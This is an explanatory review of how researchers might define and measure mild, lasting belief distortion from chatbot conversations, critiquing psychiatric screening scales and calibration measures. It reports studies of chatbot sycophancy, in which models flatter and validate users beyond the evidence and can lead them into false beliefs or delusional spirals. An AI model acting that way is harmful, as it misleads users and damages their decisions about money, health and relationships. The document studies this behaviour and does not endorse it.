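# Defining and measuring subclinical belief distortion caused by conversational AI

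## What "subclinical belief distortion" means

Subclinical belief distortion is a lasting change that leaves a person with less accurate beliefs, confidence that fits the facts less well, or less readiness to correct themselves. It is "subclinical" because it is too mild to be diagnosed as a psychotic disorder. The suspected cause is long or flattering conversation with a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. No diagnostic manual lists the condition, and the name is a working term for a harm that researchers have only begun to look for.

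Interest in the subject grew out of much more severe cases. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) describes a 47-year-old man who became convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory after a chatbot repeatedly validated his ideas, and a 26-year-old man who was hospitalized after months of intensive exchanges. Psychiatrists disagree about whether "AI psychosis" is a suitable name for such cases. OpenAI has reported that 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, which *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) converts into about half a million people. That figure counts people who show signs while using ChatGPT, and some of them were surely ill beforehand. The remaining 99.93% include anyone who has merely grown too sure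 of a business plan, a self-diagnosis or a grievance. Most attempts at measurement start from psychiatric categories, which were designed for other people.

### Delusions, overvalued ideas and psychotic-like experiences

The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Most textbook definitions go back to the German psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers, who gave three marks of a delusion: its content is false or impossible, the patient holds it with unshakable conviction, and no argument or evidence corrects it. Jaspers regarded these only as outward signs, and Feyaerts, Henriksen and Vanheule (2020), in *Delusions beyond beliefs*, describe how each of them fails. A man with delusional jealousy may have a partner who really is unfaithful. Patients' conviction often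 fluctuates, and many religious and political believers never waver. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, add that the usual marks make it hard to tell delusions from overvalued ideas, religious experience, conspiratorial thinking or superstition.

Jaspers distinguished the most characteristic delusions of schizophrenia by how they arise. Feyaerts and colleagues retell the classic case of a patient who looked at three marble tables and suddenly knew that the world was coming to an end. The patient reached this conviction without any inference, at a time when reality itself had come to feel different. Patients with such "primary" delusions seldom seek other people's agreement or treat the delusion as a reason for everyday action. By contrast, someone who spends three weeks talking himself into a theory with a chatbot has usually argued his way there step by step and sought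 agreement throughout.

His case looks more like an overvalued idea. The neuropsychiatrist Carl Wernicke coined that term in 1892 for a single emotionally charged belief that takes over the life of a patient who is not deluded. *Overvalued Ideas* (Dork, Dimenstein et al., 2026) defines it as a rigid, emotionally amplified belief that starts in normal thinking and comes to dominate thought and behaviour. The paper also calls such a belief "ego-syntonic", meaning that it fits the person's values and self-image, so the person defends it. An obsession, by contrast, is an unwanted thought that the person tries to resist. Convictions about weight in anorexia nervosa are a standard example of an overvalued idea.

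Dork and colleagues warn against treating an overvalued idea as a mild delusion, because this misses how it grows understandably out of a person's life and values. They also warn against measuring it by strength of conviction alone, because the telling feature is how much the person's life revolves around the belief. Two neighbours may be equally certain that the town council is corrupt, but one votes accordingly while the other has given up his job to prove it. According to *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs*, other members of the person's culture or subculture share an overvalued idea, whereas a delusion belongs to one person alone. This criterion fits chatbot cases badly, because a theory worked out with a chatbot has no subculture behind it, yet the chatbot has steadily agreed with the person. Even so, Augustin and colleagues think that overvalued ideas, confirmation bias and social influence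 may be better guides to what happens in previously healthy users than the disordered thinking of schizophrenia.

A psychotic-like experience is a mild or passing unusual belief or perception reported by someone without a psychotic disorder, such as hearing one's name when nobody has called or feeling as if a television programme carried a personal message. *Psychotic-Like Experiences at the Healthy End of the Psychosis Continuum* gives a prevalence of about 7% in the general population. The experiences pass in about 80% of cases and persist in about 20%. In about 7% of cases, a psychotic disorder follows.

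### The dispute over a continuum

Many researchers place all of this on one scale. *Psychotic experiences in the general population, a review* describes the scale as running from people with occasional mild hallucinations or delusions to people with severe and frequent ones, with no natural gap between them. If that is right, a chatbot that moves healthy users slightly toward the severe end is doing a small amount of the same damage that psychosis does.

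The case for continuity rests mainly on population surveys and on shared causes. *En attendant Godot*, which argues for replacing the diagnosis of schizophrenia with a psychosis spectrum, reports that between 5% (by interview) and 8% (by self-report) of people show some expression of psychosis, far more than are diagnosed with schizophrenia. It also reports that a genetic risk score for schizophrenia is associated with psychotic experiences in the general population. In *Functioning, symptom expression and risk along the psychosis continuum*, the familiar risk factors mostly had graded effects from the mild end to the severe end, with family history of psychosis among the exceptions. *A Latent Class Analysis of Hallucination-like Experiences in Nonclinical Adults* statistically grouped healthy adults by their answers and found that the groups differed in how much they reported, but hardly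 in the kinds of experience they reported.

Critics reply that much of the continuity comes from the questions. Feyaerts and colleagues found that estimates of delusion-like phenomena in the general population ranged from 3% to 91%, depending on the definition. In *Why we need more debate* (2010), the psychiatrist Anthony David quotes the opening of a much-copied interview for children, "Some people believe in mind reading or being psychic." This opening may calm a frightened patient, but it may also lead a healthy child to say yes instead of no. David also looked at what 84 adolescent outpatients with "subclinical hallucinations" had heard. The list included music, footsteps, school bells and ringing phones, none of which a trained clinician would mistake for a psychotic symptom.

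David's most useful contribution is to separate two claims that the word "continuum" can express. One is that a trait, or the risk of an illness, varies by degree across a population. The other is that a healthy person's odd belief is the same sort of thing as a patient's delusion. Blood pressure and the risk of stroke vary smoothly across a population, but a stroke either happens or does not. Comparisons of patients with healthy people who hear voices give mixed evidence. Whether the voice seemed to come from inside or outside the head barely helped to tell the groups apart, but thirty patients and none of the healthy voice-hearers attributed their voices to specific people or things, such as a device in the brain.

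A statistical review by two researchers, one of them a leading proponent of the continuum, found that symptoms spread smoothly through the population but that the underlying liability seemed to divide people into two groups. *Auditory verbal hallucinations and continuum models of psychosis* cites this result in support of a hybrid view. The evidence for a continuum looks strong for what people report on questionnaires but much weaker for what they experience. A rise of a few points in questionnaire scores after chatbot use would therefore be weak evidence that users had moved towards psychosis. An unchanged score would not show that the chatbot was harmless either, because a person can become badly overconfident about a lawsuit without having any unusual perceptions. It makes sense to define the harm in a way that does not depend on psychiatrists settling whether psychosis lies on a continuum.

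### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, in a chatbot, is a tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant, so agreeing with a true statement is not in itself sycophantic. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, trace it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers ask people to score a model's answers and then adjust the model towards the answers that scored well. Human raters tend to like answers that confirm what they already think, so the adjustment favours validation along with helpfulness. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a second language model to score flattery from 1 (very critical) to 9 (very flattering), with 5 as neutral. Across 30 tasks, replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were on average sycophantic, both on flattery and on a separate rating of agreement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale*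 (2026) began with a broader set of nine facets, including uncritical evaluation, inauthenticity, over-affiliation and hedging. Sycophancy is a feature of the replies, so researchers have to measure its effects separately, in the reader.

### A working definition in three parts

A person's beliefs can get worse in at least three ways, and each can happen without the others.

Accuracy is the share of a person's judgements that are right. Calibration is how closely their stated confidence matches that share. For example, if someone well calibrated is 70% sure of each of a hundred claims, about seventy should be true. Self-correction means revising a belief, or looking for a way to test it, when good contrary evidence turns up. Someone who gets fewer answers right but becomes correspondingly less sure is less accurate but still calibrated. Someone can also have an excellent record so far but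 have stopped checking anything, and this loss of self-correction will show only when they next make a mistake.

Probability theory gives a rough standard for how much people should correct their beliefs. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that a supplement cured her headaches, which is odds of 9 to 1. She then reads a well-run trial whose result is four times as likely if the supplement does nothing as it is if the supplement works. Her odds should fall to 9 to 4, or about 69%. She has ignored the evidence if she stays at 90% and overreacted if she drops to 10%. In practice nobody can say exactly how strong a piece of evidence is, so it is easier for studies to compare how much different groups change their beliefs than to determine how confident one person should be.

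None of the three parts requires that the person reason badly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a mathematical model of a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. In simulations, a sycophantic chatbot could still lead that user to false beliefs. Because the users were simulated, the result shows only that this is possible. But it is a good reason to define distortion by the beliefs a person ends up with, and to leave open whether the person's reasoning or the chatbot's material was at fault.

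A worsening counts as a harm only if it also persists and has consequences for money, health, work, relationships or other people. This excludes a burst of confidence that fades by the next morning, like the one a good film can produce, and a lasting mistake about the length of the Danube, which affects nobody. Distress would be a poor test of harm for chatbot users, although psychiatrists often use it to judge whether a belief has become a problem, and David reports that it does distinguish clinical groups. People who hold an overvalued idea tend to feel that it is right and meaningful, so someone may be happy while spending their savings on it.

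The definition does not mention strangeness or unpopularity. Feyaerts and colleagues observe that a rule that counted culturally atypical beliefs as delusional would include every new idea. David once treated a patient who believed that a supermarket chain was about to take over her hospital and would sell the patients as meat. The takeover was a real prospect, so anyone who judged her beliefs by their oddness could have wrongly dismissed that part. The raters in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real chatbot conversations, sensibly do not count a distorted belief as having taken hold if the information is accurate, however strongly the user believes it, or if the user explores a spiritual or creative framework without taking its claims literally. They also do not count a remark such as "That's interesting" as belief.

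Many beliefs, such as religious convictions and views on tax policy, cannot be scored as right or wrong the way trivia answers can, so researchers cannot show that someone is overconfident in them. They can record that the person has become more certain or more extreme, but to call that change a distortion they would need further evidence, for example that the person now ignores relevant facts.

### Ten claims, before and after

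Ana judges ten claims, gives each answer with 70% confidence, and gets seven right. She is well calibrated on these claims because her confidence matches her accuracy. The Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of probability judgements, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Ana's seven correct answers each contribute (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and her three errors each contribute 0.7² = 0.49, which gives an average of 0.21.

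After several weeks with a chatbot, Ana judges ten comparable claims. She now gives 90% confidence each time and still gets seven right. Her score rises to 0.25, the same as if she had answered 50% to everything. Ben also began at 70% with seven right and rose to 90%, but he now gets nine right, and his score falls to 0.09.

| | Confidence | Right out of ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben before | 70% | 7 | 0.21 |
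| Ana after | 90% | 7 | 0.25 |
| Ben after | 90% | 9 | 0.09 |

Ana and Ben both became twenty points more certain, but only Ana became overconfident, because Ben had learned something. A study that measured only how sure people felt would have recorded the same change in both.

When a person gives the same confidence c throughout and gets a share p right, the Brier score equals (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the penalty for miscalibration. Ana's rose from zero to 0.04, which accounts for her entire decline. The total score can improve even when calibration gets worse. Someone who went from seven right at 70% confidence to eight right at 95% would improve from 0.21 to about 0.18, because the gain in accuracy outweighs the new overconfidence. Studies therefore need to report accuracy and calibration separately as well as the combined score.

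Ten claims are also far too few for a real test. Someone who is right 90% of the time in the long run will still get seven or fewer out of ten about 7% of the time by chance. Ana's result would be a reason to ask her more questions.

### Compared with what?

Ana's decline does not by itself show that the chatbot caused it. She might have grown overconfident anyway, by reading about the subject or talking to a like-minded friend, or the second set of claims might have been harder. The relevant comparison is with how she would have done after the same weeks without the chatbot. This comparison can also reveal an effect when a belief hasn't changed. Suppose a man is 80% sure that his sister cheated him over an inheritance, both before and after a month of chatbot conversations. If a blunt friend would otherwise have talked him down to 50%, the conversations left him 30 percentage points more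 confident than he would have been. The same reasoning applies to accuracy and self-correction, and a before-and-after measurement alone cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot over the same period, so researchers compare groups. Comparing heavy users with light users does not work well, because they differ to begin with. For instance, Dohnány and colleagues point out that isolation and loneliness predispose people to use chatbots more often and for longer. Lonely people may also have fewer friends to correct them, whether or not they use a chatbot. Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the chatbot. With enough people, traits such as loneliness, stubbornness and knowledge end up spread about evenly over both groups, as do traits that nobody thought to measure. If the groups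 later differ by more than chance would explain, the chatbot is the likely cause.

Studies often report the size of such a difference as d, the standardised effect size, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If chatbot users average 75 on a confidence scale, the comparison group averages 70, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 5/20, or 0.25. A randomly chosen chatbot user would then score higher than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Researchers can use d to compare studies that use different scales, but it does not show whether a change is good or bad, so a group of people like Ana and a group like Ben would produce the same d for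 certainty.

Construct validity is the degree to which a scale measures what researchers say it measures. David illustrates the problem with an imaginary "malignancy scale" for tumours, which adds up points for size, appearance under the microscope, bleeding, pain and tendency to spread. Every item sounds relevant, and the totals would form a smooth continuum from healthy people to cancer patients. But some very large tumours are harmless, and the tendency to spread is what makes a growth dangerous, so a high total would be a poor guide to who has cancer. Researchers on chatbots and belief do not yet know which feature to look for, as pathologists do. If their scale added up hours of use, fondness for the chatbot, strength of conviction and oddness of ideas, it would give a high score to a devoted user with an eccentric theory that happened to be correct.

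## A survey using a psychosis-risk questionnaire

The quickest way to start measuring belief distortion in chatbot users is to give them an existing psychiatric questionnaire about odd or fixed beliefs. In July 2025, Buck and Maheux of the University of North Carolina did this with 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026) examined whether young people with possible early signs of psychosis use chatbots more than others do, and whether they discuss delusional ideas with them. After the researchers excluded 51 people who had left too many questions blank or failed an attention check, 952 respondents remained, of whom 846 had used generative AI.

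Everyone filled in the Prodromal Questionnaire, Brief Version (PQ-B). "Prodromal" refers to the period of mild symptoms before a first psychotic episode. The questionnaire has 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether familiar surroundings sometimes seem unreal, or whether other people are watching the respondent. After each yes, the respondent rates the statement "When this happens, I feel frightened, concerned, or it causes problems for me" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The ratings sum to a distress score between 0 and 105. Buck and Maheux classed the 241 users who scored 20 or more as having elevated risk, and compared them with the 605 who scored less.

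### How high scorers used chatbots

High scorers were no likelier than low scorers to have tried generative AI, but more of them used it heavily.

| | Score of 20 or more | Score below 20 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 |
| Starts six or more conversations a day | 18.0% | 9.5% | 2.10 |
| Used a chatbot on the day of the survey | 42.7% | 30.5% | 1.70 |
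| Usually spends over 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.32 |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.08 |
| Sees AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% | 2.52 |

An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. Among high scorers, 53 people used chatbots several times a day and 188 did not, so the odds were 0.28. Among low scorers, 60 did and 544 did not, so the odds were 0.11. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.5.

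Session length is the measure most relevant to the worry about long conversations, but it is the only row in the table without a statistically significant difference. The confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.84 to 2.08, so high scorers' odds of having long sessions could be slightly lower than other people's or up to about twice as high. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists use for more than 30 minutes among the differences between the groups.

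Buck and Maheux also wrote 16 statements about AI, based on the most common themes of delusions, and counted "agree" or "strongly agree" as endorsement. Depending on the statement, 13.3% to 30.7% of high scorers endorsed it, compared with 2.8% to 14.7% of low scorers. For example, 17.8% of high scorers and 3.6% of low scorers endorsed "I've discovered hidden or secret truths about the world through AI". The highest odds ratio, 6.32, was for a statement that AI provides facts about how others are working to harm the respondent, which 17.0% of high scorers and 3.1% of low scorers endorsed.

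These percentages are not rates of delusion, because people can agree with the statements without being delusional. The 30.7% figure is for a statement describing AI systems as "an attempt by powerful people to control the world", a political opinion that many healthy people hold. More low scorers (89) than high scorers (74) agreed with it. The 13.3% figure is for the statement "AI helps me learn how people are spying on or monitoring me". A woman who had used a chatbot to find the tracking app that her former husband put on her phone could truthfully agree. Even a respondent who agreed for delusional reasons may have held the belief before discussing it with the chatbot, and the survey did not record whether the chatbot encouraged it or argued against it.

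Across all users, scores on the 16 statements had a correlation of 0.40 with PQ-B scores. Part of this correlation comes from similar content in the two measures. The PQ-B has questions about suspicion of other people and being unusually gifted, and the AI statements include persecution by others and being a special or powerful person. Buck and Maheux acknowledge that their measures may overlap. Among people with low PQ-B scores, the correlation was only 0.11, so PQ-B scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in their answers to the 16 statements. Restricting the range of scores usually lowers a correlation, but a subclinical harm would have to appear among these low scorers.

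### Which came first

Each person answered only once, so the survey cannot distinguish between three explanations for a link between heavy chatbot use and unusual experiences. Frequent use might have produced the experiences. Someone who already felt watched might instead have turned to a chatbot because it was easier to trust than a neighbour. Something else, such as loneliness, could also have led to both. *Elevated prodromal psychotic symptoms lead to impaired social functioning via loneliness*, as its title suggests, ties early psychotic symptoms to loneliness, which also draws people to chatbots.

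The pattern of motives fits the last two explanations at least as well as the first. Of the four motives Buck and Maheux measured, emotional support had the strongest correlation with PQ-B scores (0.33), ahead of romance, chores and learning. The PQ-B score is a sum of distress ratings, and distressed people look for comfort. The researchers draw no conclusion about harm or benefit and call for studies that follow people over time.

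### Who scores 20 or more

An anxious student with tinnitus could score 20 on the questionnaire. She hears ringing in her ears, gets distracted by distant sounds, rambles when she talks, mistrusts people and sometimes worries about her own mind, so she answers yes to five questions. If she agrees that each experience troubles her, she gets four points for each.

A high score is supposed to lead to an interview with a clinician, who decides whether the person is at "clinical high risk". This means having mild or brief psychotic symptoms, or a family risk combined with a decline in functioning. Most people with high scores are not at clinical high risk. *Psychometric Properties of Prodromal Questionnaire-Brief Version among Chinese Help-Seeking Individuals* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes 1,461 first-time patients at a counselling centre in Shanghai who took both the PQ-B and the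 interview. At the low thresholds recommended by the questionnaire's developers, 1,384 of them screened positive. Interviewers confirmed high risk in 87 of these and psychosis in another 102, so about 86% were false positives. Xu and colleagues suggest that depression explains some of the false positives, since depressed people often feel that others think badly of them.

The problem is worse outside clinics, where true cases are rarer. Wu, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Screening of the college students at clinical high risk for psychosis*, gave the PQ-B to 23,063 Chinese students and telephoned the 10,330 (almost 45%) with a distress score of 24 or more. After telephone assessments and interviews, they confirmed 72 cases, though they probably missed a few because some students dropped out. The average student without a diagnosis scored 24.6, which is above the threshold. Wu and colleagues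 concluded that a threshold of 46 would have worked better, but by their own figures it would still have produced about 4,300 false alarms for 65 true cases.

Other researchers have chosen different thresholds. *Quick Identification of the Risk of Psychosis* found that 22 worked best for Italian students, although it compared the PQ-B with two other questionnaires and not with an interview. Buck and Maheux took their threshold of 20 from earlier work, including *The diagnostic accuracy of screening for psychosis spectrum disorders*. In that study of 145 American primary-care patients, the PQ-B detected 71% of people with a disorder on the psychosis spectrum and correctly cleared 57% of those without one. In *Community Psychosis Risk Screening*, Ellman, Schiffman and Mittal (2020) noted that researchers had validated the American screening tools only in clinical or treatment-seeking samples.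 Young people on Prolific are not such a sample.

Wu and colleagues cite earlier population studies, mainly of young people, that put the prevalence of high risk between 0.3% and 2.4%. At those rates, between 3 and 23 of Buck and Maheux's 952 respondents would be at high risk. The threshold of 20 identified 267, including those who had never used AI. Prolific may attract more troubled people than a university does, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

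The others were not necessarily well. *Psychotic-like experiences in non-clinical subgroups with and without specific beliefs* cites evidence that self-reported experiences are associated with later psychotic disorders, mood and anxiety disorders, and poorer functioning, even when clinicians do not confirm them. The safest reading of the survey is that young people who report more distressing odd experiences also use chatbots more often and more intimately. The survey does not show whether anyone's beliefs became less accurate or harder to correct.

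### A contented theorist scores three

The PQ-B can also miss cases, which is a more serious problem than its false alarms. Suppose a man has spent six weeks with a chatbot developing a theory that he believes overturns relativity, and is delighted with it. He might answer yes to the questions about "being unusually gifted or talented" and about people finding him hard to understand, and to "Do you hold beliefs that other people would find unusual or bizarre?" None of this frightens him or, in his view, causes problems, so he gives each the lowest distress rating and scores 3 out of 105. Even with the highest rating on all three, he would score only 15 and stay in the low-risk group.

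A woman about to put her savings into a business plan that a chatbot has praised might score 0 on the questionnaire. She could believe in the plan without hearing voices, seeing flashes of light or experiencing telepathy, and her friends would find the plan optimistic but not bizarre.

The question "Do you worry at times that something may be wrong with your mind?" may count in the wrong direction. Xu and colleagues followed 67 high-risk patients for two years. Sixteen developed psychosis, and patients who scored higher on this question were less likely to develop it. The numbers are small, but the finding makes sense, because people who suspect their own thinking can still check it. If the theorist came to doubt his theory and worried about how he had been led astray, his PQ-B score would rise even though his self-correction had improved.

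### Questionnaires about delusion-like beliefs

The Peters Delusions Inventory (PDI) seems better suited to healthy people. *The neurobiology of schizotypy* explains that its developers took the themes of clinical delusions and softened them with the words "as if". The common version has 21 questions, such as "Do you ever feel as if there is a conspiracy against you?", on themes including persecution, grandiosity, religion, paranormal beliefs and thought broadcasting. For each yes, the respondent rates distress, preoccupation and conviction from 1 to 5. Each of the three ratings can total 105 across the questionnaire, and adding one point for each yes gives a maximum score of 336.

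The separate ratings are the inventory's main strength. Its lead developer, Emmanuelle Peters, summed up the idea as "It is not what you believe but how you believe it". *The neurobiology of schizotypy* adds that distress over a belief distinguishes patients from healthy people better than the number of odd beliefs does. However, distress is the rating least likely to change in someone who is happily overconfident.

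Conviction would be more useful, but respondents rate it only for the beliefs on the list. The theorist might say yes to a question about being someone special, but he would then be rating his belief that he is special, not his belief in his theory. The business owner would probably have nothing to rate. Adding up the ratings also mixes the number of beliefs with the strength of each. If someone with one belief rated 5 gains another rated 2, the conviction total rises from 5 to 7, while the average falls from 5 to 3.5. Some researchers therefore prefer averages, as in *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions*. That study also found that people prone to delusion-like beliefs made decisions no more hastily than others, so a high PDI score is a poor substitute for a direct test of reasoning.

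The Community Assessment of Psychic Experiences, or CAPE, adapts the PDI. Respondents say how often they have had each experience, with answers such as "sometimes", "often" and "almost always". *Dietary intake of fish, omega-3, omega-6 polyunsaturated fatty acids and vitamin D*, a study of 33,000 Swedish women, used the CAPE's 20 questions on delusion-like and hallucination-like experiences. The researchers counted a woman as having few symptoms even if she answered "sometimes" to up to three questions, which is sensible because such questions attract false positives. The full questionnaire also covers low mood and lack of motivation. Like the PDI, it does not measure how sure someone is of an ordinary but mistaken belief, because its ratings measure how often an experience occurs.

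### Rating one belief at a time

Interview scales avoid the problem of the fixed list by letting the person name the belief. The best known for this purpose is the Brown Assessment of Beliefs Scale, which the psychiatrists Jane Eisen, Katharine Phillips and their colleagues published in 1998, with conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder and body dysmorphic disorder in mind as well as psychosis. A clinician identifies the main belief, for example "my nose is deformed", and rates it from 0 to 4 over the past week on six points:

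- how convinced the person is;
- what they think other people believe;
- how they explain any disagreement;
- whether anyone could persuade them otherwise;
- how actively they try to disprove the belief;
- whether they recognize a psychological cause for it.

The total ranges from 0 to 24 and excludes a seventh rating, which measures the sense that events refer to oneself. The developers reported excellent agreement between raters and between repeated interviews.

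The fourth and fifth items come close to measuring the kind of self-correction that matters here. An interviewer could ask the theorist what result would change his mind and whether he has looked for it. The total score is less suitable because it presupposes that the belief is wrong. Someone with a sound business plan is also convinced of it and would also deny that a psychological problem explains it, so she would get high ratings for both her conviction and her denial even though she is right. Before using the scale on healthy chatbot users, researchers would need an independent judgement of whether the belief is sound.

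The delusions part of the Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales works in a similar way. In *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience*, participants summarized their belief in one sentence, such as "my neighbor is monitoring me through cameras in my home". They then answered two questions on preoccupation, two on distress, one on conviction and one on disruption to their lives, again on scales from 0 to 4. The theorist could write down his theory and score 4 for conviction and 8 for preoccupation. He would score 0 for distress, and possibly 0 for disruption if he regards leaving his job as a sacrifice for science. For chatbot studies, the separate ratings would be more informative than the total score out of 24.

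### Does the Beck scale come closest?

Unlike the rest, the Beck Cognitive Insight Scale is mostly about how people treat their own judgements. The psychiatrist Aaron Beck and his colleagues introduced it in 2004 to measure whether patients with psychosis could step back from their interpretations and correct them. It has two subscales with 15 statements in total, each rated from 0 (do not agree at all) to 3 (agree completely).

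The self-certainty subscale has six statements, including "I can trust my own judgments at all times" and "When people disagree with me, they are generally wrong". The self-reflectiveness subscale has nine, including "I have jumped to conclusions too fast" and "Even though I feel strongly that I am right, I could be wrong". Scorers often subtract the self-certainty score from the self-reflectiveness score to get an overall index, where higher scores are better.

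On paper, this is the closest psychiatry comes to measuring the target. It could pick up both the theorist and the business owner even if neither reported anything strange, and its two subscales sound like overconfidence and self-correction. The subscales also behave as separate traits, as Kao, Wang and colleagues (2011) found no significant correlation between them in *Assessing cognitive insight in nonpsychiatric individuals and outpatients with schizophrenia in Taiwan*.

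The results in healthy people are less encouraging, starting with self-reflectiveness. In *Measuring cognitive insight in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder*, Engh, Friis and colleagues (2007) noticed that healthy Norwegians often skipped four of the nine self-reflectiveness statements. These include "My unusual experiences may be due to my being extremely upset or stressed", which makes little sense to someone who has had no unusual experiences. In *The Italian Validation of the Beck Cognitive Insight Scale*, Orfei, Porcari and colleagues (2023) analysed answers from 624 members of the public and had to remove five of the scale's 15 statements to get a clean structure. Most of the self-reflectiveness statements they removed concerned feedback from other people, which is the part most relevant to self-correction.

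Patients with schizophrenia in that study scored higher on self-reflectiveness than the public did (13.6 against 10.6). Orfei and colleagues suggest that the patients' answers reflected deep mistrust of their own judgement rather than a healthy openness to questioning themselves. A higher score can therefore mean different things in different people, and a chatbot that undermined users' trust in their own minds might appear to improve their self-reflectiveness.

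Self-certainty is measured more consistently. Orfei and colleagues found that much the same statements grouped together in patients and the public, and Engh and colleagues reported that healthy people skipped only 3% of them, compared with 14% for self-reflectiveness. But it is not clear that high self-certainty indicates a problem. In the Norwegian study, the average was 8.2 out of 18 for people with schizophrenia and 8.0 for healthy people. In Taiwan the gap was larger, 9.1 against 8.0, but still small compared with the variation within each group. On the combined index, Kao and colleagues' best threshold identified about half of the patients, along with 13% of people with no psychiatric history.

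The wording is also a problem because all six self-certainty statements are general, whereas a chatbot is likely to have strengthened one particular belief. The theorist may be certain only about gravity and modest about other things, such as his driving or his opinion of other people. He might therefore sincerely agree that he could be wrong in general. He might also agree that he is willing to listen when "somebody points out that my beliefs are wrong", because he puts every objection to the chatbot and it always gives him an answer.

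Even a perfect measure of self-certainty would not measure overconfidence. An experienced electrician, for example, may be right to think that people who disagree with her about wiring are generally wrong. Ana and Ben could give the same answers to all six statements, although only Ana became overconfident. The subscale could serve as a secondary outcome, alongside questions with known answers and a test of whether people revise a specific belief when they see good evidence against it.

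### Detecting change over weeks

A scale that separates patients from healthy people may still be useless for tracking changes in one person over a month of chatbot conversations. Tracking change requires a scale that covers a short period, leaves room for scores to rise or fall, and gives stable results when nothing has changed.

| Scale | Period covered | How a happy, overconfident user scores |
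|---|---|---|
| PQ-B | Past month | Near zero |
| PDI | "Do you ever...?" | Low, unless the belief is on the list |
| CAPE | Lifetime | Low, for the same reason |
| Brown scale | Past week | High on conviction, whether right or wrong |
| Beck scale | None stated | Raised only if certain in general |

The PDI and the CAPE ask whether someone has ever had an experience, which is enough to make them unsuitable for measuring change. Someone who has once felt persecuted should answer yes every time afterwards, so an honest respondent's score can rise but not fall. Wu and colleagues asked about the past month in the PQ-B, which is more suitable, and researchers could reword the other two questionnaires in the same way.

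Rewording does not remove floor effects, which occur when most people score close to the minimum. In Buck and Maheux's survey, users had an average PQ-B score of 13.9 out of 105, with a standard deviation of 17.1. When the standard deviation of a score that cannot go below zero exceeds its average, most people must be near the bottom while a few score very high. *Empathy, Emotion Recognition, and Paranoia in the General Population* reports a similar pattern for the PDI's four paranoia questions, with an average of 9.5 out of 64 and a standard deviation of 9.9. The result of a trial that used such scores would depend on a handful of high scorers, and it would miss small shifts in everyone else because they would answer "no" both before and after. Self-certainty scores avoid this problem because healthy people average about 8 out of 18 and can move in either direction.

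Researchers usually express steadiness as a retest correlation, which shows how well people keep their relative positions when they take the same test twice. Xu and colleagues obtained 0.87 for the PQ-B over two weeks in 46 people, and *Postdiction in Visual Awareness and Intrinsic Religiosity* gives 0.82 for the PDI. For the Beck scale, Kao and colleagues found values from 0.75 to 0.78 over four weeks in 100 people, half of them patients. A high value means little random noise, but it does not show that the score would respond if a person's beliefs changed.

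Noise in the scores makes small changes in one person hard to detect. In the Taiwanese sample, healthy people's self-certainty scores had a standard deviation of 2.49. With a retest correlation of 0.75, the difference between two scores from the same person would have a standard deviation of 2.49 × √(2 × 0.25), or about 1.8 points, even without any real change. One user's score would have to change by about 3.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Group averages are much less noisy, so a trial with 200 people in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a point, which is a standardised effect (d) of 0.2.

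Most evidence on whether self-certainty changes within weeks comes from patients. Birulés, López-Carrilero and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Insight in First-Episode Psychosis*, studied 65 people who had recently developed psychosis and were in metacognitive training, a group programme that teaches participants to notice habits such as jumping to conclusions. The patients filled in the Beck scale before the programme and after each of its eight weekly sessions. Self-certainty was significantly lower from the fourth session onward than at the start, but self-reflectiveness did not change significantly at any point.

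This is the best sign that a short questionnaire could detect a change within a month, but the conditions were favourable. The therapists were working directly on overconfidence, so patients may have learned which answers the programme encouraged. The session-by-session analysis had no comparison group, and only 28 patients attended the third session. Birulés and colleagues also mention a trial in Chinese patients with the opposite result, in which self-reflectiveness improved and self-certainty did not. The Brown scale's developers also reported that its scores changed with treatment, again in patients. A chatbot would have to make healthy people more certain, not less, and the change would probably be smaller than that produced by eight sessions of therapy aimed at the same trait.

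## A number puzzle with a known answer

Psychiatric scales can record that someone has become more certain, but not whether the person is right. With a puzzle that has a known answer, researchers can check both. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. People typically guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and then tried triples that fitted their guess, such as 8-10-12. The actual rule was "increasing numbers", so these triples fitted it too, and people took each success as support for a guess that was too narrow.

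Looking for examples that fit a guess is often sensible. Someone who suspects that strawberries give her a rash learns more from eating strawberries than from eating one of the many foods that never cause rashes. The habit misleads people when their guess covers only part of what the true rule covers, because every example that fits the guess then also fits the rule.

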